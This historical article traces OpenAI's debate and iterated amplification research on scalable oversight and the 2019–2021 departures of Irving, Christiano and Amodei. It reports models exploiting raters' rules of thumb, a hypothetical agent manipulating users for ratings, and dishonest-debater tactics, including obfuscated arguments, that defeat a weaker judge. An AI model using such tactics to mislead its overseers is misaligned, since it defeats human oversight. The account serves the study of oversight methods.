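# Departures from OpenAI in 2020–2021 and the Survival of Debate and Iterated Amplification

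## Debate and iterated amplification at OpenAI, 2017–2019

Debate and iterated amplification are two methods for training an AI system to do work that its trainers cannot check themselves. A small group at OpenAI published both in 2018. In debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers before a weaker judge, and each is rewarded for winning. In iterated amplification, a person answers hard questions by splitting them up and giving the pieces to copies of a model. A new model then learns to imitate the resulting answers, and the process repeats with the new model. By early 2021, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, the three researchers most closely tied to the two methods, had all left OpenAI, each for a different organisation. Whether OpenAI lost the methods when they left depends a good deal on what one counts as the method.

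Both methods address a problem now called scalable oversight. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines it as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform people on most of the skills a task requires. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues used the term for the milder problem of making good use of limited oversight from a human who is competent but short of time. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) gives both definitions. The OpenAI papers of 2018 already address the later, harder version, in which the supervisor lacks the skill to evaluate the system's work unaided.

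### What human feedback needs from the human

Both methods grew out of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward, which works well when somebody can specify the reward, such as the score in a video game. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) addressed tasks where nobody can. They showed a person two clips of an agent's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and asked which was better. A second network, the reward model, learned to predict these choices. It gave each clip a total score, r₁ or r₂, and estimated the probability that the person would prefer the first clip as exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)). The agent then trained to raise its score from the reward model while people continued to supply new comparisons. A simulated robot learned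 to do a backflip with about an hour of human time, and across the experiments people gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment.

RLHF relies entirely on people's ability to recognize good behaviour. Most people can recognize a good backflip, for example, even though hardly anyone could write a formula for one. RLHF loses its training signal when people can't judge the behaviour. *AI safety via debate* (2018), OpenAI's announcement of its debate work, gave the examples of an agent working in computer security and an agent coordinating a large set of industrial robots. A person shown two samples of either agent's behaviour may have no idea which is better.

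A transit system takes years to prove itself, so waiting for results is a slow way to judge its design. An alternative is to reward something measurable that usually accompanies success. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) warns that if user-reported satisfaction is used as a proxy for long-term benefit to society, an agent that optimizes hard enough for it may end up manipulating users into giving high ratings. The paper's aim was a training signal for tasks "beyond human scale" that did not rely on such a proxy.

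### Debate

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) began by ordering tasks by difficulty. A person can do the easiest tasks and can judge the results of some others that they cannot do themselves. On harder tasks, the person would misjudge the answer unless somebody pointed out its flaw, and that criticism may itself contain a flaw that somebody has to point out. The three researchers reasoned that continuing this sequence leads to a debate in which two agents keep finding fault with each other's arguments until the judge has heard enough to decide.

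1. Both agents see a question.
2. Each states an answer. (They may give the same one.)
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and picks the agent that gave the most true and useful information.
5. One agent's win is the other's loss, and each trains to maximise its own chance of winning.

The two agents can be copies of one network that improves by playing against itself, as DeepMind's Go programs did. To save human time, a model of the judge's decisions can replace the judge in most training debates, much as the reward model replaces human raters in RLHF. After training, a user can stop at step 2 and take the answer. The argument that would have followed matters mainly because the agent trained expecting it.

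Debate depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They offer it as something to test. In their example, the debaters are asked where to go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer, so Bob is ahead. Alice replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. At each point the judge might have felt sure and been wrong because they lacked a fact that one of the debaters had a reason to supply.

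A false answer is hard to defend in a debate because the liar must support every part of it, while the opponent needs to find only one weak spot. The OpenAI group tested this informally with a game in which two people see a photograph of a cat or a dog and argue over which it is before a judge who cannot see it. Each debater may reveal a single pixel. If Alice truthfully says that a small rectangle contains the cat's green eye, Bob has to invent another explanation, such as a blade of grass, and Alice can then ask why there is no green above or below it. The honest player usually won. OpenAI reported that the players generally limited how fast the judge could ask for information, to be fair to the liar, because inventing a detailed and consistent lie is hard.

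A debate can also be short. The full case for an answer is a tree of arguments and replies that is far too large to show anyone, but a debate follows only one path down it. If both players are strong and each steers towards the other's weakest point, the outcome is evidence about the whole tree, just as an amateur can learn something about which of two professionals is better by watching them play one game.

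Irving and colleagues made this idea precise with an analogy from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that classifies problems by the time or memory needed to solve them. The analogy replaces the human judge with an algorithm H that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question q. Answering questions alone, H can solve the problems in the class P. If one debater proposes an answer x for H to check, the problem becomes whether some x exists that H accepts, written ∃x H(q, x). This gives the class NP, where solutions may be hard to find but are easy to verify. If an opponent can reply with any y, the first debater wins only with an x that survives every reply, written ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), which gives a class one level above NP. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question,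 optimal play solves every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. In their scheme, supervised learning on human answers corresponds to P, training against a human's verdict on a single output to NP, and debate to PSPACE.

The theorem is close to a restatement of a textbook fact about PSPACE, and the proof takes two sentences. It makes the strong assumptions that the debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, and that the judge, though limited in computing power, never makes a mistake. Irving and colleagues say that these are only analogies. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) later tightened them by giving protocols in which the debater on the correct side has the higher expected payoff even when its running time is limited.

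#### The experiment with digits

Language models in 2018 could not hold a debate, so the one machine experiment in the paper used images of handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard dataset. The judge was a small network trained to guess the digit from only four or six of the image's non-blank pixels. Two debaters saw the whole image, and one argued for the true digit while the other argued for a false one. They took turns revealing pixels to the judge and could not alter them.

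| Pixels revealed | Judge's accuracy on random pixels | Honest side wins, liar may change its story | Honest side wins, liar names its digit first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

Requiring the liar to commit to a digit at the start accounted for about two thirds of the gain from debate with four pixels and about half of it with six. Without that rule, an honest debater who moved first in the four-pixel game won 51.0% of the time, barely above the judge's accuracy on random pixels. With the rule, Irving and colleagues played a separate game for each of the nine possible lies and scored the image for the liar if any of them worked, so the honest debater had to win all nine. The rule still helped the honest debater, who could choose pixels that were evidence against one particular wrong digit.

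The result is narrower than the headline figures suggest. The debaters were a search procedure rather than trained agents, and it tried 10,000 continuations per move with full access to the judge. The experiment therefore gives evidence on whether honesty wins under strong play, but not on whether training would find such play. The debaters could also reveal only true pixels, which made them much weaker opponents than debaters who can say anything. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, a DeepMind paper also from 2018, calls the experiments promising but raises similar concerns. It says they leave open whether the central claim holds for statements that nobody can easily fact-check, and whether people can judge fairly when the debaters are better than they are at persuasion and deception.

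Irving and colleagues had many worries of their own about debate. People tend to accept arguments for what they already believe. Debate also focuses on a single point, so it works badly for conclusions that rest on many weak pieces of evidence. Even simple statistics are awkward. To settle the average height of the world's population, the debaters must repeatedly divide the population in half until they reach one person. In the Future of Life Institute podcast *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving* (2019), Irving said it would be "super embarrassing" to propose an elaborate safety scheme that could not answer such a question quickly. He had a fix for the simple case (pick a person at random and score the claim by its squared error), but not for a forecaster who predicts rain by intuition after seeing a lot of weather.

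### Iterated amplification

In amplification, a human answers questions with help from copies of a model, and there is no opponent as there is in debate. Christiano and colleagues write H for a human expert, X for the model in training, and Amplify^H(X) for H working with as many copies of X as the task needs. H receives a question, puts a series of subquestions to copies of X, and uses the answers to compose a final one. X then learns to give that final answer directly through ordinary supervised learning. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) summarizes the method as repeatedly training the model to imitate a human who has access to the model.

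At first X answers at random, so the human can answer only questions that need no help. X learns to copy those answers. The human can then answer slightly harder questions by giving X the pieces, and X learns those answers too. As this repeats, the human working with copies of X stays slightly more capable than X alone, and X keeps learning from the team's answers. To save human time, another model, H′, learns from recorded sessions how the human splits questions and combines answers, and then does most of the splitting and combining. If all goes well, X ends up approximating what an enormous team of copies of H would have said. X need not reason in the same steps, because the splitting served only to produce training data, and it may find shortcuts that treat the problem as a whole.

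DeepMind's AlphaZero improved by a similar loop, in which a slow search produced better moves for a fast network to learn. But the rules of Go determine who won, whereas amplification has no external score, and the goal is expressed only through how the human chooses subquestions and weighs the answers. To compare two designs for a transit system, the human might ask what each costs, whom each serves well or badly, and what could go wrong, then decide how much each answer matters. Christiano and colleagues hoped that X would learn such value judgements through the same process that made it competent.

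Iterated amplification requires that a person coordinating several copies of the model X do better than a single copy. The improvement can be small. If ten copies together do 10% better than one, X still has something to learn from, even if the copies work inefficiently and one after another. Christiano and colleagues cite human organisations as evidence that coordination helps, and add that coordinating copies of a model involves no office politics. This argument shows only that the claim is plausible, and they left a convincing demonstration to future work.

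Their experiments used five toy problems:

- applying a permutation many times over;
- evaluating a chain of variable assignments;
- adding up a function over all inputs that match a wildcard pattern;
- finding the distance between two points in a network;
- finding the root of the tree that contains a given point.

Each task splits easily into smaller problems. For instance, applying a permutation 2k times amounts to applying it k times and then k times more. A hand-written algorithm did the splitting, and no human took part. Amplification kept up with a model trained on the correct answers, with at worst a modest slowdown, while using about twice as much computation per question. That model needed tens of millions of correct answers, whereas amplification was given none for whole problems, apart from the elementary facts that H could look up. Amplification called the splitting algorithm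 between 6,000 and 24,000 times, depending on the task.

So the loop can be stable even though the model learns from a target that depends on the model itself, which was a useful finding in 2018. Christiano and colleagues say that the experiments provide no evidence about whether people can break up interesting real-world questions. OpenAI's announcement, *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), also said that the idea was at a very early stage and that the team planned to bring in real people later.

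### One question through both methods

How many prime numbers are there from 1 to 16? There are six: 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13. Suppose that the human can add, and can test whether a single number is prime, but cannot count primes over a range. (Prime counting is one of the examples that Irving and colleagues give for debate, with ranges so large that no computer could check every number.)

In the debate, Alice falsely claims that there are seven primes from 1 to 16. She must give a count for each half of the range, so she claims four from 1 to 8 and three from 9 to 16. Bob challenges the second half. Alice splits her three into one from 9 to 12 and two from 13 to 16, and Bob challenges the two. She then claims one prime in 13–14 and one in 15–16. Bob challenges 15–16, and Alice, who must now name the prime, says 15. The judge finds that 15 is 3 × 5 and gives Bob the win, having done four small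 additions and one test. Doubling the range adds one round, so a debate over a billion numbers would take about thirty. If Alice had given the true count, six, Bob would have had no false claim to challenge.

In amplification, the human first tests single numbers, and the model learns the results. For a pair such as 15–16, the human asks the model about each number and adds the two answers, and the model learns to answer for pairs directly. The process repeats with blocks of four, eight, and sixteen numbers, until the model can give the total, six, without splitting the block. The wildcard task in the 2018 experiments has the same structure, because filling in one wildcard with 0 and then with 1 splits the sum in two.

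If the model has wrongly learned that 15 is prime, amplification carries the mistake into the count for 15–16 and then into every larger block that includes it, so the final answer is seven. The basic procedure has no step for finding such mistakes. In a debate, Bob has an incentive to find the mistake, but that helps only if he can. In the interview, Irving gave the example of a debater who claims that there are no black swans when there is exactly one in the world. If the opponent is too weak to find that swan, the false claim stands. Debate fails in the same way when neither side can find the flaw in a long argument, which researchers later called an obfuscated argument.

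Unlike debate, amplification also depends on the human to think of the right subquestions. Irving described a panel assessing a job application while the candidate's name quietly affects everyone's judgement. If nobody thinks to ask about the name, splitting the question further won't reveal its influence, whereas a debater could win by mentioning it. He thought debate "cognitively kinder" for this reason. He said that Christiano and Andreas Stuhlmüller, who worked on decomposing questions at the research organisation Ought, leaned towards amplification. They would have the human first ask how to choose a vacation well, and go on from there.

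Debate and amplification are closely related in theory. The complexity class PSPACE has one definition based on games of polynomial length, which corresponds to debate, and another based on recursion of polynomial depth, which corresponds to amplification. Irving and colleagues showed how to turn one method into the other gradually, for example by training amplification's question-asker to expose inconsistencies in the answers. It is therefore reasonable to trace some later schemes to both.

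### Who did the work

Christiano originated amplification and was the first author of its paper, as he had been of the RLHF paper the year before. Irving was first and corresponding author on debate. In the Future of Life Institute interview, he said he developed the idea by thinking about amplification and discussing it with Christiano. He had imagined training one model to explain another's answers, then a further model to explain the explanations, but this seemed ridiculously complicated. Then DeepMind's AlphaGo showed how well machines could learn zero-sum games through search. If each added model looked for flaws in the one before, the setup became a two-player game. Amodei was the last author on all three papers and co-wrote both of the company's announcements. Buck Shlegeris, second author on amplification, had apparently left before the paper appeared in October 2018, since a footnote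 describes his contribution as work done while at OpenAI.

The work also involved people outside OpenAI. The RLHF paper had six authors, three of whom gave DeepMind as their affiliation. One of those three, Jan Leike, also commented on early versions of debate. Chris Olah helped design the debate experiments, and John Schulman reviewed the debate paper in detail. Amanda Askell worked with Irving on how to test debate with human participants. In a talk at a London conference in 2018, Askell presented debate as one of the methods OpenAI was exploring and argued that it needed social scientists. Much of the knowledge was therefore in print, or known to people elsewhere, before any of the principal authors resigned, which complicates the view that the ideas could spread only if people changed employers.

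### What can outlast a team

A team that breaks up may leave behind a problem, a method or a line of experiments, and these do not last equally well.

The problem of scalable oversight survives most easily, because it lasts as long as someone considers it unsolved, and new researchers can approach it with different methods. DeepMind's 2018 paper proposed recursive reward modelling, in which AI assistants that were themselves trained on human feedback help a person evaluate the next system. At Anthropic in 2022, Bowman and colleagues had people answer hard questions while chatting with an unreliable language model, and found that the pairs did better than either the model or the people alone. This study is clearly work on scalable oversight, but it used no debate and trained no model on decomposed answers, so it is little evidence of whether debate or iterated amplification survived.

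A method survives only if someone publishes new work on the method itself. Debate met this condition by 2019, when *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* used a formal model to study when debate rewards honesty. Work on the method continued in 2025 with *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, which changed the rules. A citation is weaker evidence that a method has survived. For example, *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) credits iterated amplification with the idea of breaking hard evaluations into simpler ones, but builds its own protocol from quite different parts.

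Borderline cases will be common, partly because the inventors loosened the definition. When Filan asked what had happened to debate, in *Preparing for Debate AI with Geoffrey Irving*, Irving, by then at DeepMind, answered that he was still working towards it, and that in the most general sense debate is just the idea of models critiquing themselves. That definition seems too broad to be a useful test, since nearly every laboratory that has trained a model to find faults in another model's output would count as continuing debate. A stricter definition requires two sides with opposed rewards and a judge weaker than either. In the talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Sam Bowman calls a later debate agenda a fork of a longer series of ideas and names the 2018 paper in particular, which puts the agenda somewhere between inheritance and reinvention. All of these senses of survival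 concern research. As of October 2026, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* reports no documented case of a leading AI company using such protocols in production.

A line of experiments is the easiest of the three to lose, because it depends on code, trained participants, a budget and small lessons that seldom reach a paper. In one informal debate at OpenAI, on a question about quantum computing, the judge misunderstood how Irving had framed the question. Nobody noticed, and the debate was harder for the honest side until the end. Irving concluded that judges should be able to speak during the debate, and he later told Filan that the 2018 design was wrong to keep the judge silent. In March 2019 the project had yet to learn most of its lessons. In its language work so far, one model gave one answer and a person rated it. Irving said nobody on the project had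 ever run the kind of human-subject experiment they now needed.

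## Experiments with people and language models, 2019–2020

*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), by Irving and Askell, proposed debate experiments that needed no machine learning. People would play both debaters and the judge until AI systems could debate in ordinary language. Researchers in human-computer interaction already used a similar technique, in which a hidden person plays a machine that does not exist yet, but in these experiments everyone would know that no machine was involved. Irving and Askell wrote in OpenAI's announcement of the paper that the company was starting this research and hiring full-time social scientists for it.

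Irving and Askell worried most about the judge. With debate, someone who can follow an argument they could not have invented might reach better answers than they would alone. But a judge who readily accepts whatever confirms their prejudices would reward the debaters for appealing to those prejudices. Irving and Askell guessed that debate improves people's judgement if their ability is above some threshold and worsens it if their ability is below, and they did not know on which side most people fall.

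Good test questions are hard to find. The experimenters must know the answer to tell whether the debate worked, but the judge must not know it, and the wrong answer has to sound plausible. The judge also needs something to check, so the result of a coin toss that only the debaters saw would be a poor question. Human liars give themselves away by their tone or hesitation, which an AI system might not do, so Irving and Askell suggested showing judges finished transcripts. They also wanted to know whether honesty was the winning strategy. Debaters picked at random might not show this, since honesty could win only because nobody had practised lying.

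### Physics questions before a lay judge

Irving told Filan that he hired Beth Barnes to run the human experiments. Barnes had previously been a research assistant to Shane Legg, DeepMind's chief scientist, according to the podcast AXRP (2021). *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate* (Barnes, Christiano et al., 2020) describes the work that Barnes, Christiano, Irving and Long Ouyang did in the second half of 2019.

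The team began with a fairly conventional design in which debaters would take turns writing statements of up to 350 characters, and many workers from an online marketplace would read the transcripts and pick a winner. The team planned to compare the workers' accuracy after reading a debate with their accuracy before reading anything and after reading a single explanation that might be right or wrong. But the workers rushed. When the team switched to smart, motivated judges who could question the debaters and spent about an hour on a debate, the judges still did not reliably find the right answer.

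So the team dropped the statistical comparison and set a much higher standard. Judges had to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time, with at most ten minutes to read and decide. The team could see within a few debates if a new rule fell far short of this, and move on to the next one.

The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short, tricky problems that need little mathematics. One is about what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. The level stays the same, because floating ice displaces its own weight of water and the air weighs almost nothing. The debaters had to understand why an answer was right, so the team had trouble with a question about slinkies. Videos showed the answer, but none of the debaters or experimenters could find a compelling explanation.

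In each debate, one person honestly defended the right answer, while the other defended a worse one using any tactic that worked. Whenever the dishonest debater found a trick, the team tried to write a rule against it.

The liars' most basic trick was evasion. One, asked whether it mattered if the density of the ice varied, claimed not to understand and asked a different question in return. The team responded by structuring the debate. Both debaters set out a short argument of two to four claims at the same time, then each objected to parts of the other's. One disputed objection became the subject of the next round, and so on down to a very narrow question, with the winner of the last round winning the debate.

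Narrower questions made ambiguity a bigger problem. In a debate about an iceberg with air trapped inside, the liar argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so water spills out of the tub. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, it does displace more water, but water doesn't have to spill. If it means the ice and the air together, displacing more water would cause a spill, but the displacement doesn't increase. The liar could choose whichever meaning protected the claim under attack, and the honest debater had 250 characters to explain the switch to someone who already found displacement confusing.

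Barnes and colleagues addressed this by adding cross-examination. A debater could question a copy of the opponent from the moment of the ambiguous statement. The copy has no information about which part of the argument was attacked later, so it cannot adjust its answer to fit. If it always answers that "the iceberg" means the ice alone, the honest debater attacks the step from displacement to spilling. If its answers vary, the honest debater shows the judge the contradiction. Models are easy to copy, but with people the team relied on good faith. A debater who got an unexpected answer could rewind the debate to the original statement and continue from there.

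In theory, cross-examination also expands the class of problems that debate can solve from PSPACE to NEXP, which includes problems whose solutions are exponentially long. As in the 2018 theorem, the result assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power.

More fixes followed in 2020, and Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update: Obfuscated arguments problem* (2020), list them.

| Problem | Change to the rules |
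|---|---|
| The liar makes true claims that together suggest something false | The debaters can argue about whether the claims support the answer |
| It is unclear what it takes for a statement to be true | The debate is about which of two answers is better |
| The liar returns to the same question for ever | Choosing the next topic costs a debater a small part of their score |
| The liar claims 99.99% confidence where 98% is right, and wins 98% of the time | Debaters earn points for accurate probabilities instead of for wins |
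| The honest debater knows that two claims cannot both be true, but not which is false | Each probability takes the opponent's earlier answers as given |

They also changed how they chose judges. A judge had to get all five critical reasoning questions right and at least one easy physics question wrong.

Neither write-up gives an overall success rate, and the team tested its rules mostly on itself and its contractors. These tests are reasonable evidence that the rules had flaws, since one lie that reliably works shows that a set of rules fails. They are much weaker evidence that the fixes work, because a cleverer liar might get around them.

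### Obfuscated arguments

In 2019, Barnes played both sides of a debate about whether water squirts equally far from two pipes. She was confident that it must if there is no friction, since otherwise one could build a perpetual motion machine. But she could also use Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's pressure to its speed, to argue that one pipe squirts farther. When she switched back to the honest side, she was fairly sure this argument was wrong but could not say where.

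By December 2020, obfuscated arguments like this one, whose flaw neither debater can find, had become the main obstacle. Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. Nobody has published the factors, but a standard test proves that the number is not prime without finding them. Suppose that Bob truthfully says it is not prime, and Alice says it is. Extended to about a thousand steps, their example works like this:

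1. If the number is not prime, it has a factor no larger than its square root. Alice therefore divides the range up to the square root into 1,024 blocks, chosen so that a factor would be equally likely to lie in any of them.
2. She makes 1,024 claims, one for each block, that the block contains no factor. If they are all true, the number is prime.
3. In fact 1,023 of the claims are true and one is false. Bob knows that there must be a false one, but he doesn't know which it is. Neither does Alice.
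4. Bob may challenge one block. His chance of picking the right one is 1 in 1,024, or about 0.1%.
5. Even if he picks the right one, the block contains far too many numbers to check. Alice divides it again, and Bob has to guess again.

If Bob could reliably choose the right block, he could factor the number. His only other response is that one of Alice's claims must be false because his own proof is sound. But his proof depends on a long argument that the test for primes works, and Alice can likewise insist that this argument contains a mistake somewhere. The steps the judge checks are always correct in Bob's argument and almost always correct in Alice's. If the rules accept an argument until somebody finds a flaw, Alice wins, but if they reject any long argument that might contain one, Bob loses too.

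Barnes and Christiano didn't expect this example to defeat debate, because Bob might persuade the judge that factors are much harder to find than mistakes in a proof, so failing to find one means little. They were more worried about physics, where they could build obfuscated arguments for every question they had been studying, and where honest arguments looked much the same. In one comparison, two honest arguments had each reached about thirty claims with less than half of the argument written out. The debaters' largest disagreement over any lowest-level claim was about 100% against 96%, so a judge would often have needed to be at least 99% sure to side with the honest debater.

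Their general method needs no special facts about numbers. To defend a false claim F, Alice picks a related statement A that is about 50% likely to be true. She then asserts A, and also that if A is true, so is F. Exactly one of these assertions is false. If A is true, it is the second, because F is false; otherwise, it is the first. She can split each assertion in a similar way, and after ten rounds she has 1,024 assertions, only one of them false.

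This undermined much of the appeal of debate, which was that a judge could assess an enormous argument by following one path through it. Barnes and Christiano concluded that when debaters have limited power, a judge can trust only arguments that are small enough to search for a flaw or robust enough to survive a few. In complexity theory terms, debate fell from NEXP to MA, the class of problems where a checker can use random numbers to quickly verify a proof it is given. And if the debaters can check that many steps, there would be little reason to hold a debate, because they could write out their whole arguments and have a model that imitates a human look for mistakes.

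A reader suggested that Bob could start a new debate about whether Alice's argument is the suspicious kind. Barnes agreed that this was the obvious next step, but she worried that Bob's reasons might come from experience, such as a physicist's sense that a certain approach makes problems messy, which debate is bad at conveying to a layperson. She also said that the team had not systematically checked whether other experts could find the flaws, so the empirical case rests on one group's work with a few physics problems. Irving and others had raised the theoretical possibility of such arguments years earlier, but the team was surprised by how often a liar could make them in ordinary language.

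Amplification can fail in the same way, even though no participant is trying to deceive the human. Suppose the human asks copies of the model whether each of the 1,024 blocks contains a factor. The model answers no every time, with 99.9% confidence, and is wrong once. The human wrongly concludes that the number is prime, and the next model learns to give that answer. A careful human might notice that the small chances of error add up to a large one, but the same caution would lead them to reject long arguments that are sound.

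Barnes argued more generally that the equivalent of an obfuscated argument in amplification is a way of splitting the question that includes subquestions the model cannot answer. Without unpacking the whole tree, people cannot always distinguish such a split from one that leads to the right answer. She planned to write a longer explanation, but a reader who later looked for it could not find one, and the case against amplification remains much less developed than the case against debate.

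In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Irving recalled that Barnes's group went through quick cycles of finding and fixing flaws until they reached this one and "stuck on that one". He thought that any method of scalable oversight would probably run into it with a strong enough model, and said that there was still no good solution. (Prover-estimator debate, from 2025, avoids the problem only under an extra assumption.)

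### Task decomposition at Ought

Ought was meanwhile testing an assumption behind both methods, that people can do complicated work in small pieces when nobody sees the whole, which it called factored cognition. Ought (2018) describes two web apps, Mosaic and Relay. In Mosaic, people answered questions by asking subquestions. In Relay, they could divide the work however they liked. In one relay experiment, each person spent ten minutes on a programming problem and then passed the code to someone who had seen none of the earlier work. People solved some of the problems this way, but less efficiently than one person working alone.

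Ought then moved from dividing up tasks to dividing up the evaluation of an expert's work. In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (Ought, 2020), an expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and made a claim about it that was either very likely true or very likely false. The expert supported the claim with subclaims and short quotations from the review, and another expert chose quotations that counted against it. Each judge saw one step in isolation, whereas a judge in a debate usually sees the whole exchange. If the judges' combined verdict was that a step probably failed, the whole argument failed.

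The experiment covered 49 claims, 24 of them true. In the results below, precision is the share of accepted claims that were true, and recall is the share of true claims that the judges accepted.

| Form of the argument | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim alone | 100% | 8% | 55% |
| Claim and quotations | 82% | 36% | 65% |
| Claim, subclaims and quotations | 91% | 42% | 69% |

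Rejecting every claim would have given an accuracy of 51%. The improvement is also weaker evidence than it appears, because the researchers chose how to combine the judges' scores after seeing the results, separately for each row. Under a different setting, accuracy on the fullest arguments fell to 59% and precision to 60%. Judges disagreed widely about the same steps. Ought called the method brittle and said the results didn't show whether adding subclaims made a real difference.

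The mistakes are more informative than the averages. One mistake involved the false claim that a film featured a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotations called the characters "kids" and "brats", which fits teenagers, but the reviewer meant immature adults. The evidence for this was spread across the review, and the opposing expert could answer only with short quotations. The expert could see the flaw but had no way to show it to the judge, whereas in Barnes's debates neither side could find the flaw. Ought proposed building larger arguments and letting experts explain their objections, but had not yet tried either.

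On this evidence, decomposition worked some of the time, on arguments that averaged about four steps. Amplification would need it to work over far more steps. Ought hoped to reach arguments five levels deep and eventually to evaluate claims about whole collections of books.

The two projects shared ideas and people. William Saunders, a researcher on the film review experiment, built the web interface for OpenAI's later debates.

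### From people to language models

Irving told Filan that he, Christiano and Amodei had been working on safety methods with thought experiments and toy mathematical models, and had reached a point where the methods involved people and machines talking problems through. People could take the place of AI debaters for a while, but to learn whether the methods worked, the group had to try them on language models. They started by teaching a model to write what people prefer, which was simpler than debate or amplification.

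In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, including Amodei, Christiano and Irving, applied RLHF to OpenAI's GPT-2. About 5,000 human comparisons were enough to teach it to continue a text in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style. For summarization, they used 60,000 comparisons, and the models learned to skip the preamble and copy whole sentences from the article. The raters liked these summaries very much. The researchers suspected that the raters were relying on simple rules of thumb and that the models had learned to exploit this, a mild case of the problem that debate and amplification were supposed to solve.

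The group chose summarization because it seemed that a person could judge a summary by reading only the article. Irving later decided that this was wrong. A good summary may explain jargon that the article leaves undefined, and some summaries in one dataset converted currencies at rates that the writers had looked up elsewhere. A judge would have to check those facts too, which became one of Irving's reasons for later work on models that cite evidence.

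Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues returned to summarization in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), with more careful data collection and larger models. Ouyang had worked on the physics debates, and Christiano and Amodei were again among the authors. For Reddit posts, people preferred the new model's summaries both to the human-written ones in the dataset and to those of much larger models that had only learned to imitate human summaries. But when the researchers pushed a model too hard towards a high score from the reward model, people liked its summaries less.

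In the paper's closing discussion, the researchers said they were particularly interested in tasks where people can't easily evaluate the output, and suggested training AI systems to help people evaluate it, which is close to the idea behind amplification. But models didn't argue with each other or split up questions in either paper, so neither counts as new work on debate or amplification itself. The two papers did provide a language model that could learn from human judgements and some experience of collecting those judgements well, both of which debate and amplification would need.

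By December 2020, OpenAI had written detailed rules for debate and had trained language models with human feedback, but it had published no experiment that combined the two. It was also unclear whether models could learn to debate under the new rules. Barnes and colleagues suspected that cross-examination left the game without an equilibrium, because a debater has to be unpredictable to some copies of itself while agreeing with others. Without an equilibrium, at least one debater could always do better by changing its strategy, so training might never settle down.

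Barnes and Christiano saw two ways around obfuscated arguments. One was to identify a restricted class of arguments whose flaws debaters can reliably find. The other was to find grounds for trusting what a model has learned from patterns in data, without requiring it to justify each answer step by step. Christiano had proposed an approach to this called learning the prior, in which people judge general assumptions that a model then uses to make predictions. They thought machine-learning experiments or theory would probably be better for studying this second route than more experiments with people. They published this assessment on 23 December 2020, while both still worked at OpenAI.

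## Who left, who stayed and where they went

Six days after Barnes and Christiano published their assessment, OpenAI announced that Dario Amodei was leaving. Christiano left about a month later. Amodei founded the AI company Anthropic with a group of former colleagues, and Christiano started a research non-profit. Irving, who invented debate, had moved to DeepMind about a year earlier, so OpenAI had already continued working on debate for some time without him.

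### Irving's move to DeepMind

In April 2019 Irving was still speaking for OpenAI. In a talk that month, *Safety at OpenAI* (2019), he divided the company's technical safety work among four subteams:

- Reflection, which trained models by asking people questions and aimed for answers that people would endorse on reflection;
- Clarity, which tried to interpret what happens inside neural networks;
- Robustness, which dealt with accidents during training and bad behaviour on unusual inputs;
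- Foresight, which studied how neural networks change as they grow.

Debate and amplification both belonged to Reflection. Irving led that team, as he later wrote in *Why I joined AISI* (2024).

The exact date of Irving's departure is uncertain, but several facts narrow it down. Barnes was still a research assistant at DeepMind in January 2019, according to the Future of Life Institute's *BAGI bios* (2019), a set of conference biographies, so Irving must have hired her at OpenAI after that. He then worked with her on the physics debates in the second half of 2019. He co-wrote the 2019 paper on fine-tuning GPT-2 but not the 2020 paper on summarization, which came from his old team.

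A comment Irving wrote under *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* (2024), a post about the agreements OpenAI asked departing staff to sign, also helps date his departure. He said that he left before his "cliff", the date when an employee's first equity vests, and never had any vested equity. A cliff usually comes a year after the grant, and a former employee who worked there in 2017 wrote in the same thread that OpenAI was then purely a non-profit and gave its staff no equity. If Irving's equity dated from about 2019, he had probably left by the spring of 2020. He seems most likely to have left in late 2019.

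Christiano said in *AMA* (2021), an online question-and-answer session, that Irving's departure had left him managing the alignment team, which worked on getting AI systems to do what people intend. The OpenAI Foundation, whose board Christiano has since joined, says he led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, but does not mention Irving's time in charge of the Reflection team.

Work on debate continued at OpenAI after Irving left. Barnes went on with the experiments, and after his departure she and Christiano probably made most of the 2020 changes to the rules and identified obfuscated arguments as the main obstacle. When Christiano, who had also helped invent debate, left too, nobody who had written the 2018 paper remained at OpenAI.

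### December 2020 to February 2021

OpenAI (2020) announced Amodei's departure on 29 December, having told its staff earlier that month. He was vice president of research and set the company's research direction with Ilya Sutskever. According to his LinkedIn profile, he led the safety team from 2016 to 2018 and then directed research more broadly, including the work on GPT-2 and GPT-3. He co-authored both of the 2018 papers, but by 2020 he mainly worked on other things.

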